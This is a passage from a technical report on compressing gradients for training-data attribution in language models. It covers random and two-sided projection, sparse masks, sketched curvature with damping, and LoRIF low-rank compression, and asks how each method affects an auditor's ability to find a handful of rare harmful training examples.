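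Normalisation layers don't fit the scheme, because their gradients are not built from products of an input and an output vector. *dattri-LLM* (2026), an attribution library, projects these gradients in the ordinary way, which adds little overhead because they are small. For linear layers, the library uses different random seeds for the input and output sides, and each seed must be the same on every machine.

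### The noise that two-sided projection adds

For two examples of one token each, with all vectors scaled to length 1, the dot product of their gradients at one layer is the dot product of the layer's inputs times the dot product of its output gradients. Two-sided projection estimates these two dot products separately, from sketches of only 64 numbers, and multiplies the estimates.

Suppose the two examples have the same input activations but orthogonal output gradients, so their true similarity is 1 × 0 = 0. The sketched output factor should be 0, but it has noise of 1/√64, or 0.125. The sketched input factor is close to 1, so the product of the two has about the same noise. A dense projection to the same 4,096 numbers has noise of 1/√4,096, or 0.016.

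| Cosine between inputs (output gradients orthogonal) | Two-sided noise, 64 × 64 | Dense noise, 4,096 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 0.5 | 0.065 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.127 | 0.016 |

When both the inputs and the output gradients are unrelated, two small errors multiply and the two methods are equally good. When one side matches, the sketch is noisier than a dense projection. With k numbers on each side, the noise in the matched case is about 1/√k and the sketch has k² numbers, so halving the noise takes 16 times the storage, compared with four times for a dense projection. Matching the dense projection's noise of 0.016 would take 4,096 numbers on each side, which would not compress this layer.

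The matched case resembles a pair of similar texts that train the model differently. A token's input activations depend on the text up to that point, and its output gradient depends on what the model should have predicted next. Where secure and insecure versions of the same program diverge, their input activations are nearly identical but their output gradients differ. If the query is insecure code, the harmless examples most similar to it have the noisiest scores.

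Ranking two such examples by their similarity to the query is also harder. A dense projection to 4,096 numbers put two gradients in the right order 99.9% of the time when their difference had a cosine of 0.05 with the query. If both examples and the query share the same input activations, a 64 × 64 projection gets the order right only about 66% of the time. Reddy and colleagues, who compared secure and insecure code, projected each layer to 32 × 32 numbers before a further low-rank compression to 64 numbers. Before that compression, the noise is about 0.18 when the input activations are shared.

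These figures are for a single token in a single layer, but real scores sum over many tokens and layers. If each example has T tokens that contribute equally, with inputs unrelated from token to token, only the T pairs of matching tokens have the larger noise, and their errors partly cancel. The total noise then falls from 0.127 to 0.035 with 16 tokens and to 0.020 with 100, but never below the dense value of 0.016.

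Averaging over layers reduces the noise here, as it does for dense projection. If 200 layers contribute equally, the noise drops from 0.127 to 0.009 even in the one-token case, and a true similarity of 0.05 would stand out clearly.

Neither kind of averaging is guaranteed to reduce the noise. If one token or one layer holds most of the gradient, the noise stays near 0.127. If the inputs of every pair of tokens have a cosine similarity of 0.5, the noise in one layer stays above 0.06 however long the text is. A small change of meaning often affects only a few tokens, so averaging may not reduce the noise much for an auditor looking for such changes.

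### Dropping coordinates before sketching

GraSS saves time by ignoring most of the gradient. Hu and colleagues point out that the gradient of a single example often has many zeros, because common activation functions switch off part of the network for any given input. They also argue that many of the remaining parameters are redundant. GraSS has two steps:

1. Keep a fixed random subset of the gradient's entries (a random mask) and discard the rest.
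2. Compress the kept entries to m numbers with the sparse transform.

The compute needed to project a gradient depends on how many entries the mask keeps rather than the size of the model. A variant replaces the random mask with a learned one, chosen so that dot products between masked gradients correlate with those between full gradients on the training data. Rare examples have little effect on an average correlation, so the learned mask could still drop the parameters that matter for those examples.

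FactGraSS adapts the method to linear layers. To get 4,096 numbers, it keeps 128 of a layer's input activations and 128 of its output gradients, multiplies them to form a small gradient of 16,384 entries, and compresses that with the sparse transform. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs and a text of 1,000 tokens, the approximate operation counts are:

| Method | Building the full gradient (millions) | Compression (millions) |
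|---|---|---|
| Dense projection | 16,800 | 68,700 |
| Fast transform | 16,800 | 400 |
| Sparse transform, one bucket per entry | 16,800 | 17 |
| Two-sided projection | 0 | 530 |
| FactGraSS | 0 | 16 |

FactGraSS still has the noise of two-sided projection because it samples each side separately. If the entries are evenly spread, keeping 128 per side gives noise of about 0.09 in the matched case, somewhat lower than the 0.127 for a 64 × 64 projection. If a few large entries dominate, the result depends on whether the mask kept them.

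Hu and colleagues measured accuracy with the LDS on four models. The smallest was a network with 110,000 parameters that classifies handwritten digits. With 8,192 numbers per example, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.44, and compression took 10.8 seconds for dense projection, 2.4 for the fast transform and 0.5 for the sparse transform. On the next two models, an image classifier (ResNet-9, 4.8 million parameters) and the music model, the methods came apart:

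| Compression to 8,192 numbers (whole model) | ResNet-9: LDS | ResNet-9: seconds | Music model: LDS | Music model: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast transform | 0.475 | 82 | 0.401 | 270 |
| Sparse transform | 0.475 | 17 | 0.386 | 21 |
| GraSS, random mask | 0.455 | 0.4 | 0.341 | 2.7 |
| Random mask alone | 0.424 | 0.1 | 0.147 | 0.5 |

GraSS was about 100 to 200 times faster than the fast transform and lost 4% of its score on one model and 15% on the other. For the music model, the GraSS mask kept 524,288 entries, about 4% of the total. If two examples differ in only ten parameters, a random mask of that size misses all ten about two times in three. Every example shares the same mask, so any parameters it misses are missing across the entire dataset.

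The comparison with LoGra used GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. The sketch sizes here are per layer.

| Numbers per layer | LoGra: LDS | FactGraSS: LDS | Two-sided random mask alone: LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.119 | 0.113 | 0.103 |
| 1,024 | 0.182 | 0.178 | 0.148 |
| 4,096 | 0.234 | 0.236 | 0.239 |

FactGraSS scores slightly below LoGra at the two smaller sizes and about the same at the largest, 4,096. The scores come from 50 retraining subsets and have no error bars, so the differences at 4,096 are best treated as a tie. At that size, compression took 22.2 seconds with LoGra and 6.3 seconds with FactGraSS. Replacing LoGra's two Gaussian matrices with sparse transforms took 137 seconds, because 64 buckets per side are too few for the GPU to run efficiently.

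On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a billion tokens of web text, Hu and colleagues measured only speed, though they also looked at a few retrieved examples. They describe compression as up to 165% faster than LoGra, but their rates at 4,096 numbers per layer (73,811 tokens per second against 26,863) work out to 175% faster. Compression is a small part of the job, so throughput including the gradient computation rose by only about 18%, from 7,367 to 8,681 tokens per second. That shortens a billion-token run on one GPU from 38 hours to 32, a modest saving that an auditor has to weigh against the risk of dropping the relevant coordinates.

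### Dropout as compression

*Toward Efficient Influence Function* (Zhang and Amiri, 2025) uses the mask on its own and calls it dropout, after the training technique that switches off random parts of a network. The method keeps between 16 and 128 gradient entries per example and computes influence scores from only those entries. Compressing GPT-2's gradients for 1,000 texts took 9.8 seconds, compared with 454 seconds for the fast transform. Computing the gradients themselves still takes the same amount of computation.

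They derive an upper bound on the error that is lower for dropout than for Gaussian projection. They acknowledge that an upper bound can be far above the actual error, so this does not show that dropout is more accurate. In their tests, dropout's results varied more from run to run than Gaussian projection's with two entries, and the two methods were about equally stable with eight or more.

Tiny sketches can be surprisingly accurate. On four text-classification tasks, Zhang and Amiri flipped 20% of the training labels and fine-tuned a small language model with low-rank adapters. With 16 numbers per example and the smaller adapters, dropout and Gaussian projection detected the flipped labels about equally well, with AUCs within 0.005 of each other on every task. On Pythia-6.9B, fine-tuned on text from six sources, using 128 of the 6.9 billion gradient entries was enough for the top-ranked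 training example to come from the same source as the query 83% of the time, compared with 17% by chance.

Both tasks are much easier than an audit, because a fifth of the labels were wrong and the sources, which included news articles, database queries and Java code, differed in almost every respect. With 128 entries, the noise in a cosine is at least about 0.09 even when the gradient is evenly spread, so a single match of 0.05 could not be picked out from a million ordinary examples. The retraining test on Pythia-1.4B was less favourable to dropout. Removing the 10% of examples that dropout ranked highest left the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) at 25.51, compared with 25.52 after removing a random 10%. Removing 40% gave 26.80, compared with 26.49 for random removal and 26.79 for LoGra.

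On the music model, a random mask scored less than half as well as the sparse transform, so good results with random masks on one model may not carry over to another. Hu and colleagues call the effectiveness of random masks surprising and leave the explanation to future work.

### Selecting components instead of projecting

A developer can choose which weight matrices' gradients to keep instead of dropping entries at random. Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared this with random projection in *Select or Project?*, using a 1.2-billion-parameter model and 988 prompts and answers from its fine-tuning data. They had another model paraphrase each example, then checked whether the paraphrase's gradient had a higher cosine similarity with the original's gradient than with the gradients of four similar-looking alternatives. In a harder version, they paraphrased only the prompt and let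 the model write a new answer. Guessing among the five candidates gives an accuracy of 0.20.

The model has 113 weight matrices, including the embedding layer. At each step, a greedy algorithm added the matrix that most improved retrieval.

| Representation | Paraphrased examples | Model-written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 0.993 | 0.218 |
| Best greedy selection | 0.998 | about 0.36 |

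Random projection also did worse than the greedy selection in both versions. Yet with a sketch whose length was 1% of the parameter count, its cosines on the paraphrased examples almost perfectly matched those of the full gradient. On model-written answers, the full gradient is barely better than guessing, so an accurate sketch of it also does poorly.

The gain on paraphrased examples is about five of the 988. The gain on model-written answers is much too large to be due to chance alone. However, the algorithm chose its components by their accuracy on the benchmark, so its accuracy on new queries is probably lower. Each query had only five candidates, and the study covered a single model. The benchmark also assumes that the original example is the right answer, but when the model writes its own reply, other training data may have influenced that reply more.

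Selection took about 4 GPU-hours and the projection experiments took more than 900, but those experiments used sketches of 1% and 5% of the parameters, or 12 and 60 million numbers per example, far more than ordinary pipelines keep. The greedy selection that did best on paraphrases used just under 5% of the parameters, so storing its gradients directly could take up to 900 times as much space as TrackStar's sketches.

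An auditor can combine the two approaches by projecting each layer separately, as LoGra does. Because dot products add across layers, the auditor can then score any subset of layers from the stored sketches without recomputing gradients. TrackStar pools layers before projecting, which limits the choice to whole blocks. Choosing the subset well requires known harmful examples, because the layers that best match harmless paraphrases may not be the ones that a rare harmful example changes. Choe and colleagues also cite earlier findings that a subset of layers does not capture an example's full influence.

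## What happens when curvature is estimated from sketches

The noise formulas for random projection cover plain dot products. Most large pipelines also correct their scores for curvature, and they can't store the full curvature matrix F, which has 49 quintillion entries for a 7-billion-parameter model. They build a small matrix from the sketches instead, and the influence score becomes

Pq·(PFPᵀ + λI)⁻¹Pg

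PFPᵀ is an m × m matrix. If F is the average of ggᵀ over the training gradients, PFPᵀ is the same average over their sketches. At m = 4,096 it has about 17 million entries, and one GPU can easily invert it.

### Why preserving distances is not enough

Compression can change the inverse far more than it changes distances. An example's self-influence is its score when the query is the example itself. Without damping, the average self-influence across the training set is the trace of F⁻¹F, which equals the rank of F, the number of independent directions among the training gradients. A million gradients with billions of entries each are generally independent, so the average is about a million. The same identity holds for the sketches, but their rank is at most 4,096 because each sketch has only 4,096 entries. Compression therefore cuts the average self-influence by a factor of at least 244, even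 though the same projection keeps every squared distance within about 22% of its original value.

Scores shrink most along directions with low curvature, which few training examples use. Because the scores don't all shrink by the same factor, their ranking can change.

Preserving distances isn't necessary either. Suppose P keeps all d entries of the gradient but multiplies one of them by 1,000. Distances change drastically, but the undamped score stays exactly the same because the inverse of PFPᵀ cancels that factor.

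### Without damping, the sketch must reach the rank

Hu, Hu and colleagues build their first theorem on this cancellation. The theorem concerns the range of F, the set of all combinations of training gradients. If P sends no nonzero vector in the range to zero, the undamped sketched score is exact for any two gradients in the range. If m is smaller than the rank of F, P must send some nonzero vector in the range to zero. That vector has a positive true self-influence but a sketched self-influence of zero, so no percentage bound on the error can hold for the whole range.

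For a million independent gradients, m would have to be a million. The sketches would then take 2 terabytes at 2 bytes per number, compared with 8 gigabytes at m = 4,096. Storage grows with the square of the number of examples, so the 365 million that Chang and colleagues used could need 266 petabytes.

The vector that P maps to zero may be a combination of gradients rather than the gradient of any single training example. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that any real example gets a bad score, but the fall in average self-influence shows that some do.

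### With damping, the effective dimension takes over

Damping makes the requirement much milder. The effective dimension is the sum of σ/(σ + λ) over all the eigenvalues σ of F, so a direction adds nearly 1 to the sum if its curvature is far above λ and nearly 0 if it is far below. If every gradient has length 1, the eigenvalues add up to 1, and the effective dimension cannot exceed 1/λ. At λ = 0.001 it is at most 1,000, even if the rank of F is a million.

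The second theorem says that if m is of order (effective dimension)/ε², then with high probability

|sketched score − exact score| ≤ ε √(g·F⁻¹g) √(q·F⁻¹q)

for all g and q in the range. The exact score on the left includes damping, while the self-influences on the right do not.

The proof writes each gradient in the range of F as g = F^½y. The exact and sketched scores then differ only in that the exact score contains F(F + λI)⁻¹ and the sketched score contains G(G + λI)⁻¹, where G = F^½PᵀPF^½ is the curvature after sketching. These two matrices are within ε of each other if G + λI stays within a fraction ε/2 of F + λI in every direction. Where the curvature is far below λ, the damping makes up most of both sums, so even a large relative distortion of F has little effect. The accuracy P needs in each direction is therefore weighted by σ/(σ + λ), and these weights add up to the effective dimension.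 An older style of argument requires P to preserve every direction equally well, which would need m of order rank/ε².

A matching lower bound shows that Gaussian projections can't do better in the worst case. The proof uses a curvature matrix with k directions of curvature λ and some of much lower curvature. Random projection always distorts some of the k directions more than others, and the bound comes from a gradient along the most distorted one.

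For k = 1,000 and m = 4,096, the squared length of the worst direction typically more than doubles. For a gradient chosen before P, the typical error in squared length is only 2.2%. The theorem has to cover the worst direction because it guarantees accuracy for all gradients at once, not just most of them.

### Two-sided sketches

Two-sided projection, which compresses a layer's inputs and output gradients separately, needs a different proof because its random weights are no longer independent. Hu, Hu and colleagues analyse it together with K-FAC, a common approximation that treats a layer's curvature as the product of an input-side matrix and an output-side matrix. The projection error then splits into an input error, an output error and the product of the two. Each side must be accurate to about ε by itself, so each needs a sketch size of order (its effective dimension)/ε². The layer's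 sketch size is the product of these two sizes, so it grows as 1/ε⁴, the same rate as for plain dot products when one side matches.

If the unstated constant in the theorem is 1, a layer sketch of 64 × 64 numbers can handle an effective dimension of 16 on each side at ε = 0.5. At ε = 0.1 it can handle only 0.64, less than one direction, while a dense projection to the same 4,096 numbers can handle 41 directions in total. Without damping, the sketch size on each side must be at least as large as the rank of that side's matrix, which could be as high as 4,096 for a layer of width 4,096. The theory does not yet cover EK-FAC, which corrects the eigenvalues of K-FAC.

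### Queries that the training data does not cover

When F is the average of ggᵀ, every training gradient is in its range. A query gradient can lie partly outside that range, since a million training gradients span at most a million of the billions of dimensions. The part outside has an exact influence score of zero with every training example. A sketch can mix this part with directions inside the range and produce a spurious score, which Hu, Hu and colleagues call leakage.

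The toy model with an untouched third parameter, c, shows how this happens. Suppose the sketch stores two numbers, a and b + c. A query whose gradient lies only along c then has the same sketch as a query along b. At λ = 0.1, the rare example B gets a score of 5 for the c query, which is also its exact score for the original query that depended on b. Its correct score for the c query is zero.

Their bound on leakage for unit gradients is ε(1/λ + 2‖F‖/λ²) times the length of the query's out-of-range part, where ‖F‖ is the largest eigenvalue. The bound falls as 1/√m. But it needs m of order rank/ε² even with damping, because the proof requires P to preserve the whole range almost perfectly, as well as the right angle between the range and the rest of the query. Covering k queries at once adds only about log k to this requirement. With λ = 0.001 and ‖F‖ = 0.1, the expression in brackets is 201,000.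 Exact scores between unit gradients cannot exceed 1/λ = 1,000, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.005.

This gap in the theory matters for audits because a query about a behaviour that rarely appears in the training data is likely to have a large component outside the range, and m = 4,096 is far below the rank the bound requires.

### Tests on three small models

Hu, Hu and colleagues tested the theory on logistic regression and a small neural network, both trained on handwritten digits, and on the image classifier ResNet-9, trained on two classes of photographs. Each model had 5,000 training examples and 500 held-out queries, so the rank was at most 5,000. They used the sparse transform and repeated each test with five independent projections.

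The eigenvalues fell off quickly in all three cases, so at moderate damping the effective dimension was far below the rank. The 95th percentile of the error began to fall once m was around the effective dimension, and then fell roughly as the theorem predicts. The effect of leakage also shrank quickly as m grew.

Sketches matched the damped score most closely under strong damping, because it leaves little curvature for the sketch to distort. But the LDS, which compares predictions with actual retraining, was usually best at an intermediate λ, so a close match to the damped score did not guarantee good attribution. At the best λ, sketches of 10 to 100 times the effective dimension were enough to approach the highest attainable LDS. If the same multiple held for a dataset with an effective dimension of 1,000, the sketch size m would be between 10,000 and 100,000.

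These tests support the predicted scaling on small image models but provide little evidence about rare examples. Of the 2.5 million pairs of training examples and queries, 125,000 can have errors above the 95th percentile. The error is also measured as a fraction of the undamped self-influences, which are very large for rare gradients.

### Ten examples in a million

Suppose all gradients in a dataset of a million examples have length 1, and the gradients of ten harmful examples share a direction in which no other gradient has a component. The eigenvalue of that direction is 10/1,000,000, or 10⁻⁵. If λ = 10⁻³ and the query's gradient points in the same direction, the exact score of each harmful example is 1/(10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³), or about 990.

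The theorem bounds the error relative to the undamped self-influence, which is 1/10⁻⁵ = 100,000, so it allows an error of up to ε × 100,000. At ε = 0.1 that is 10,000, ten times the score. At ε = 0.01 it is 1,000, so the sketch could lose the entire score and still be within the bound. Guaranteeing the score to within 10% requires an ε of about 0.001. If the effective dimension is near its limit of 1,000, m would have to be on the order of a billion, a thousand times the number of training examples.

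The guarantee weakens as the shared direction becomes rarer:

| Examples sharing the direction | Exact score | Worst case: error allowed at ε = 0.1 | Typical case: lowest average score at m = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 91 | 10 | 89 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 446 |
| 10 | 990 | 10,000 | 797 |
| 1 | 999 | 100,000 | 803 |

Rarity affects the guarantee when curvature is estimated from sketches, because the theorem's error scale includes the inverse of the curvature, and that inverse is largest along rare directions. Rarity had no effect on the guarantee for plain dot products.

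### The typical loss

The last column of the table comes from a different kind of theory, which describes the average effect of a random projection rather than its worst. LeJeune, Patil and colleagues (2022), in *Asymptotics of the Sketched Pseudoinverse*, proved that for large matrices a sketched damped inverse behaves on average like the exact inverse with a different damping constant, μ. For a Gaussian projection, μ satisfies

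μ = λ + μ × (effective dimension at μ)/m

The sketch acts as extra damping, effectively raising λ to a larger value μ. Along a direction with curvature σ, the score falls from 1/(σ + λ) to 1/(σ + μ). The score barely changes when σ is large, but loses a fraction of roughly (effective dimension)/m when σ is small.

For unit gradients, μ is at most λ + 1/m. With m = 4,096 and λ = 0.001, μ is at most 0.00124, so the ten harmful examples have an average score of at least 797, a loss of at most about a fifth. Random variation adds an error of about 2%. The loss could reach about half with m = 1,024, and about 6% with m = 16,384.

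This argument gives only an order of magnitude and does not guarantee the result for any particular example. It assumes that the gradients were fixed before P was chosen, and it does not cover the worst of a million scores. LeJeune and colleagues extended the theory beyond Gaussian projections and found in experiments that several fast sketches follow it. Two-sided projection has dependent weights and may behave worse. Still, the typical loss is much smaller than the worst-case theorem allows, and when the query matches the harmful examples this well, they still score far above unrelated ones.

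The extra damping from shorter sketches may also explain why longer sketches sometimes give worse attribution. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, tried eight sketch sizes from 128 to 20,480 for *TRAK*, which uses no explicit damping. For a ResNet-9 trained on 3,072 photographs, the best size was 512. A sketch longer than 3,072 can capture the undamped curvature of this dataset exactly, so the better result at 512 suggests that the damping from the shorter sketch was useful. If so, an auditor who changes the sketch size m without retuning λ also changes the effective damping.

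### Correcting for curvature before or after projection

A pipeline can avoid inverting a compressed matrix by whitening the gradients first, which means multiplying each one by (F + λI)^(−½). The dot product of two whitened gradients equals their influence score. Projecting them afterwards only adds error to this dot product, which the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma bounds, so the sketch dimension m doesn't have to reach the rank of F.

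However, whitening needs the curvature of the full model. For large models, developers can feasibly compute only rough versions of it, such as one scale per parameter or K-FAC. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) compared such approximations against retraining, but did not attribute their errors to sketching. It reports that more faithful curvature generally gave better attribution, although the gains narrowed as the models approached convergence. The largest loss came from K-FAC's assumption that curvature factorises into an input side and an output side, and correcting the eigenvalues recovered only part of that loss.

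Estimating curvature after projection avoids that assumption, because the small matrix can record how any two numbers in the sketch vary together. An auditor can also change λ at any time by inverting the small matrix again, whereas whitened sketches require another pass over the training data for each new λ. The drawbacks are the extra damping and the weaker worst-case guarantee.

TrackStar rescales individual parameters before projecting, then applies a second correction estimated from the sketches. Sindlinger and colleagues fitted K-FAC to gradients they had already compressed, although it was designed for full gradients. Their K-FAC results therefore include error from both the compression and K-FAC's own approximation, and don't show how well K-FAC would do on full gradients.

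A third option is to correct only the query. The auditor computes (F + λI)⁻¹q with uncompressed curvature, projects the result, and takes its dot product with ordinary sketches of the training gradients. Wang and colleagues developed a solver, ASTRA, that could perform the first step. It starts from an EK-FAC estimate and refines it over a few hundred iterations per query, using small batches of training data. This takes more computation per query than inverting a small matrix, but the stored sketches need no curvature correction.

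These options can be compared on a harder version of the rare-example case. Let the query have a cosine of only 0.05 with the harmful direction. The rest of the query lies either along a common direction with curvature 0.1 or outside the range of F. The other training gradients are spread thinly over many directions. With a dense projection to 4,096 numbers for the whole model and λ = 0.001, the harmful examples' score exceeds the noise in an unrelated example's score by these factors:

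| Method | Rest of query along a common direction | Rest of query outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Plain dot product | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Whiten, then project | 29 | 3.2 |
| Project, then estimate curvature | 62 | 3.2 |
| Correct the query, then project | 63 | 3.2 |

The largest of a million noise values is typically about 4.9 times the standard deviation, so a factor of 3.2 still leaves the harmful examples below hundreds of unrelated ones. All three curvature corrections solve the problem when the rest of the query is common, because they shrink the common part and most of the noise it creates, but none helps when the rest of the query lies outside the range of F, where there is no curvature to divide by. The first two corrections in the table also make different assumptions about F. Whitening uses the exact matrix, which no large pipeline has, so its figure of 29 is optimistic.

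TrackStar estimates curvature from sketches of both query and training gradients. This can reduce leakage along directions that many queries share. It can't help with a single query, because adding one query's gradient to the curvature matrix rescales all of that query's scores by the same factor.

### Whether weak directions can be dropped

Hu, Hu and colleagues conclude that, with damping, low-curvature directions can be discarded without degrading the approximation. This is true by the measure in their theorem. In the rare-example case, dropping the harmful direction entirely causes an error of 990, only 1% of the undamped self-influence of 100,000, but it also gives the ten harmful examples a score of zero. Relying on the conclusion in an audit is therefore unsafe, even if the damped influence score is exactly what the auditor wants.

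Methods that keep only the strongest directions can remove the direction completely. Random projection does not, and at m = 4,096 it lowers the typical score by at most a fifth.

There is also evidence that weak directions improve the match with actual retraining. Wang and colleagues trained small neural networks on 6,144 images from each of two datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. They computed the curvature-corrected query gradient, then kept only the directions whose estimated eigenvalues exceeded a cut-off, varied from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁵. They used λ = 10⁻⁴, much smaller than the 0.0052 in their main experiments on the same data, so that the weak directions could affect the result.

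To test each version, they drew 100 random halves of the training data and trained 50 models on each half, or 5,000 models per dataset. The LDS was substantially lower when they kept only high-curvature directions. It also kept rising as the solver refined the low-curvature directions, after the high-curvature ones had settled.

Hu, Hu and colleagues describe this finding as evidence about leave-one-out effects, but the experiment removed half the data at a time. It shows that weak directions help predict the combined effect of many examples, but not how much they help with a single rare one. The eigenvalues were also estimated with EK-FAC, so some directions may have been misclassified.

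In the main experiments, more accurate inversion improved the LDS in almost every setting. For ResNet-9, the LDS rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6 with ASTRA averaged over several models. Weak directions can't explain all of that gain, because averaging removes training noise and EK-FAC makes additional assumptions for image networks of this type.

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) used K-FAC to split the weight matrices of language models into components ordered by curvature. The components with the lowest curvature were the most likely to be involved in reciting memorised training text word for word. This fits the rare-example case, where a direction that only a few examples use has low average curvature. The study examined weights rather than gradient sketches, and memorised text is not necessarily harmful, but the result suggests that an auditor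 looking for the effects of a few specific examples has good reason to keep low-curvature directions.

Keeping weak directions doesn't mean setting λ close to zero. Hu, Hu and colleagues got the best LDS in their tests at intermediate damping, so very weak directions probably add error as well as information. The LDS is also a poor guide to the right λ for finding rare examples, because they barely affect it. Strong damping could improve the average score while shrinking the advantage that curvature correction gives to rare examples.

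## Low-rank compression fitted to the data

Developers choose a random projection without looking at the gradients. They can instead examine the gradients first and keep only the directions in which the gradients are largest. The standard tool for this is the singular value decomposition (SVD).

The training gradients form the rows of a matrix G, with one row per example. The SVD of G gives perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, …, each with a singular value s. The squared singular value s² is the sum, over all examples, of the squared component of the gradient along that direction. These values add up to the total squared length of the gradients, often called their energy. Low-rank compression keeps the r directions with the largest s² and stores each gradient's components along them. No other linear sketch that stores r numbers per gradient loses less total energy.

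If a gradient lies entirely within the kept directions, compression preserves its dot product with every query exactly, whereas random projection would add noise. Compression turns any gradient entirely outside those directions into a vector of zeros.

### How frequency decides what survives

The million unit-length gradients from the earlier example have a total energy of 1,000,000. The direction that only the ten harmful examples share has an s² of 10. A separate direction shared by 10% of the data has an s² of 100,000.

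As many as 100,000 directions could have an s² of 10 or more, so a sketch needs 100,000 numbers to guarantee that it includes the harmful one. With r = 4,096, the harmful direction is kept only if fewer than 4,096 others have more energy. Otherwise, all ten examples become zero vectors and score zero for every query. This loss is only 0.001% of the total energy, so it can't be detected from a report that the compression kept 99% of the energy. A random projection to 4,096 numbers would make the ten examples' scores noisy but preserve the length of each gradient to within about 1%.

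If developers compute the SVD after a random projection, the loss is less complete. The projection gives the ordinary gradients small components in every direction, so the harmful gradients usually overlap a little with the directions the SVD keeps. When r is far below the sketch size, the harmful gradients then keep a small part of their length.

Gradient length matters as well as frequency. If the ten harmful gradients were ten times as long, their s² would be 1,000 instead of 10. Scaling every gradient to length 1, as cosine similarity does, removes the protection that extra length gives.

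*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* offers some indirect evidence that real models behave this way. Each memorised example has sharp curvature in its own direction, so the average over the dataset is nearly flat. Directions shared by many examples keep a moderate average curvature. In one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, memorised passages activated the weaker half of the directions 23% more strongly than ordinary text, while ordinary text activated the strongest tenth 26% more strongly. Removing the low-curvature parts of the weights suppressed recitation but also harmed arithmetic and factual recall.

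Correcting for curvature before choosing the directions does not solve the problem. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) proves that when the queries are unknown, the top k directions of the whitened gradients give the best linear sketch of k numbers for influence scores. The best sketch is the one with the lowest error for the worst query, averaged over the training examples, and ten examples in a million barely affect that average. If F is the average of ggᵀ, whitening changes the energy of a direction with curvature σ from σ to σ/(σ + λ), which keeps the directions in the same order. At λ = 0.001, the common pattern still has 100 times the energy of the harmful direction, down from 10,000 times.

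### Truncating only the curvature

A pipeline can store whole gradients, or random sketches of them, and use the top r directions only for the curvature correction. It then treats the curvature in every other direction as zero. With damping λ, a direction with curvature σ that is left out of the correction gets the weight 1/λ instead of 1/(σ + λ), which keeps the plain dot product along that direction, multiplied by 1/λ.

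The next table compares the options at λ = 0.001 for a query that points in the same direction as the training example. The curvature σ is s² divided by the number of examples, which is 0.1 for the common pattern and 0.00001 for the harmful direction.

| Method | Example of the common pattern | One of the ten harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 9.9 | 990 |
| Store only the top r directions | 9.9 | 0 |
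| Store whole gradients, truncate the curvature | 9.9 | 1,000 |
| Random projection to 4,096 numbers (lowest average) | 9.9 | 797 |

Truncating only the curvature overweights the harmful examples by 1%, but it overweights moderately common patterns more. If 1,000 examples share a direction, its curvature is 0.001 and its exact score is 500. If the truncation drops that direction too, its score doubles to 1,000, and the harmful examples no longer score higher than a pattern a hundred times as common.

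### How LoRIF works

LoRIF, the method of Li and colleagues, uses low-rank compression twice: once on each example's gradient and once on the curvature. For each layer, it works as follows:

1. Project the gradient from both sides, as LoGra does, to a matrix of d₂ × d₁ numbers.
2. Approximate this matrix by uvᵀ, where u has d₂ rows, v has d₁ rows, and both have c columns. Store only u and v.
3. Rebuild the projected gradients from these factors in batches, treat them as the rows of G, and compute the top r directions and singular values.
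4. Invert the damped curvature using only those r directions.
5. Compress the query gradient in the same way and score it against every stored example.

The second step reduces d₁ × d₂ numbers to c(d₁ + d₂), or from 4,096 to 128 for a 64 × 64 projection with c = 1. Power iteration finds u and v by repeatedly multiplying by the matrix and its transpose, which amplifies the strongest direction relative to the others. Li and colleagues use 8 rounds for c = 1 and 16 for higher ranks.

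The fourth step relies on the Woodbury identity, a formula for inverting a simple matrix plus a low-rank one. LoRIF uses the sum GᵀG instead of the average, so λ must be larger by a factor of the number of examples. The inverse is approximately

(GᵀG + λI)⁻¹ ≈ (1/λ)I − Σ wᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ, with wᵢ = sᵢ²/(λ(λ + sᵢ²))

where the sum runs over the top r directions. In a kept direction, 1/λ minus wᵢ comes to exactly 1/(sᵢ² + λ), the correct weight. The final score is

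(q·g)/λ − Σ wᵢ(vᵢ·q)(vᵢ·g)

The first term is the plain dot product and covers every direction in the projected space. The second term reduces the contribution of common directions. LoRIF therefore truncates only the curvature at this stage, and a rare direction that the first two steps preserved still contributes to the score.

The compression saves a lot of memory. In one type of GPT-2 small layer, Li and colleagues project gradients to 192 × 768 numbers, or 147,456. A full curvature matrix for gradients of that size would take 87 gigabytes at 4 bytes per number, while 4,096 directions take 2.4 gigabytes. With c = 1, each example needs 960 numbers for that layer.

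Li and colleagues argue that the dropped directions matter little because the training gradients have little energy in them on average and the correction would give them little weight anyway. The average is misleading for the ten harmful examples, whose squared component in their shared direction is 1, while the average over all training gradients is 0.00001. The point about the correction still holds for these examples, because with λ = 1,000 on the scale of GᵀG, the missing correction is only 1% of the score.

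The size of the error depends on λ, which LoRIF sets to a tenth of the average s² among the top directions. If the top 4,096 directions held 80% of the energy of a million unit gradients, λ would be about 20, and the harmful examples would be overweighted by about 50%. Setting λ this way also limits the error, because no dropped direction can have an s² above the kept directions' average of 10λ. Truncation can therefore multiply a dropped direction's weight by at most 11.

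Their public code has an option called a tail correction that replaces the zero curvature in the dropped directions with a single average value. This lowers the weight of moderately common patterns but slightly penalises the rarest ones. In the earlier example, if the dropped directions had an average curvature of 0.0001, the harmful examples would score 909 instead of 990.

The dropped directions hold a substantial share of the energy. Li and colleagues decomposed the projected gradients of 100,000 training examples for each of three models. In GPT-2 small and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3, the top tenth of directions held between 36% and 49% of the energy, and the weaker half held between 17% and 28%. Keeping the plain dot product in the dropped directions therefore matters for common examples as well as rare ones.

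### What rank 1 can drop

The second step of LoRIF carries a different risk, because whatever the factors u and v omit is missing from both terms of the score. Whether they capture a passage depends on the other parts of the same document, so they can omit a harmful passage even if the dataset contains thousands like it.

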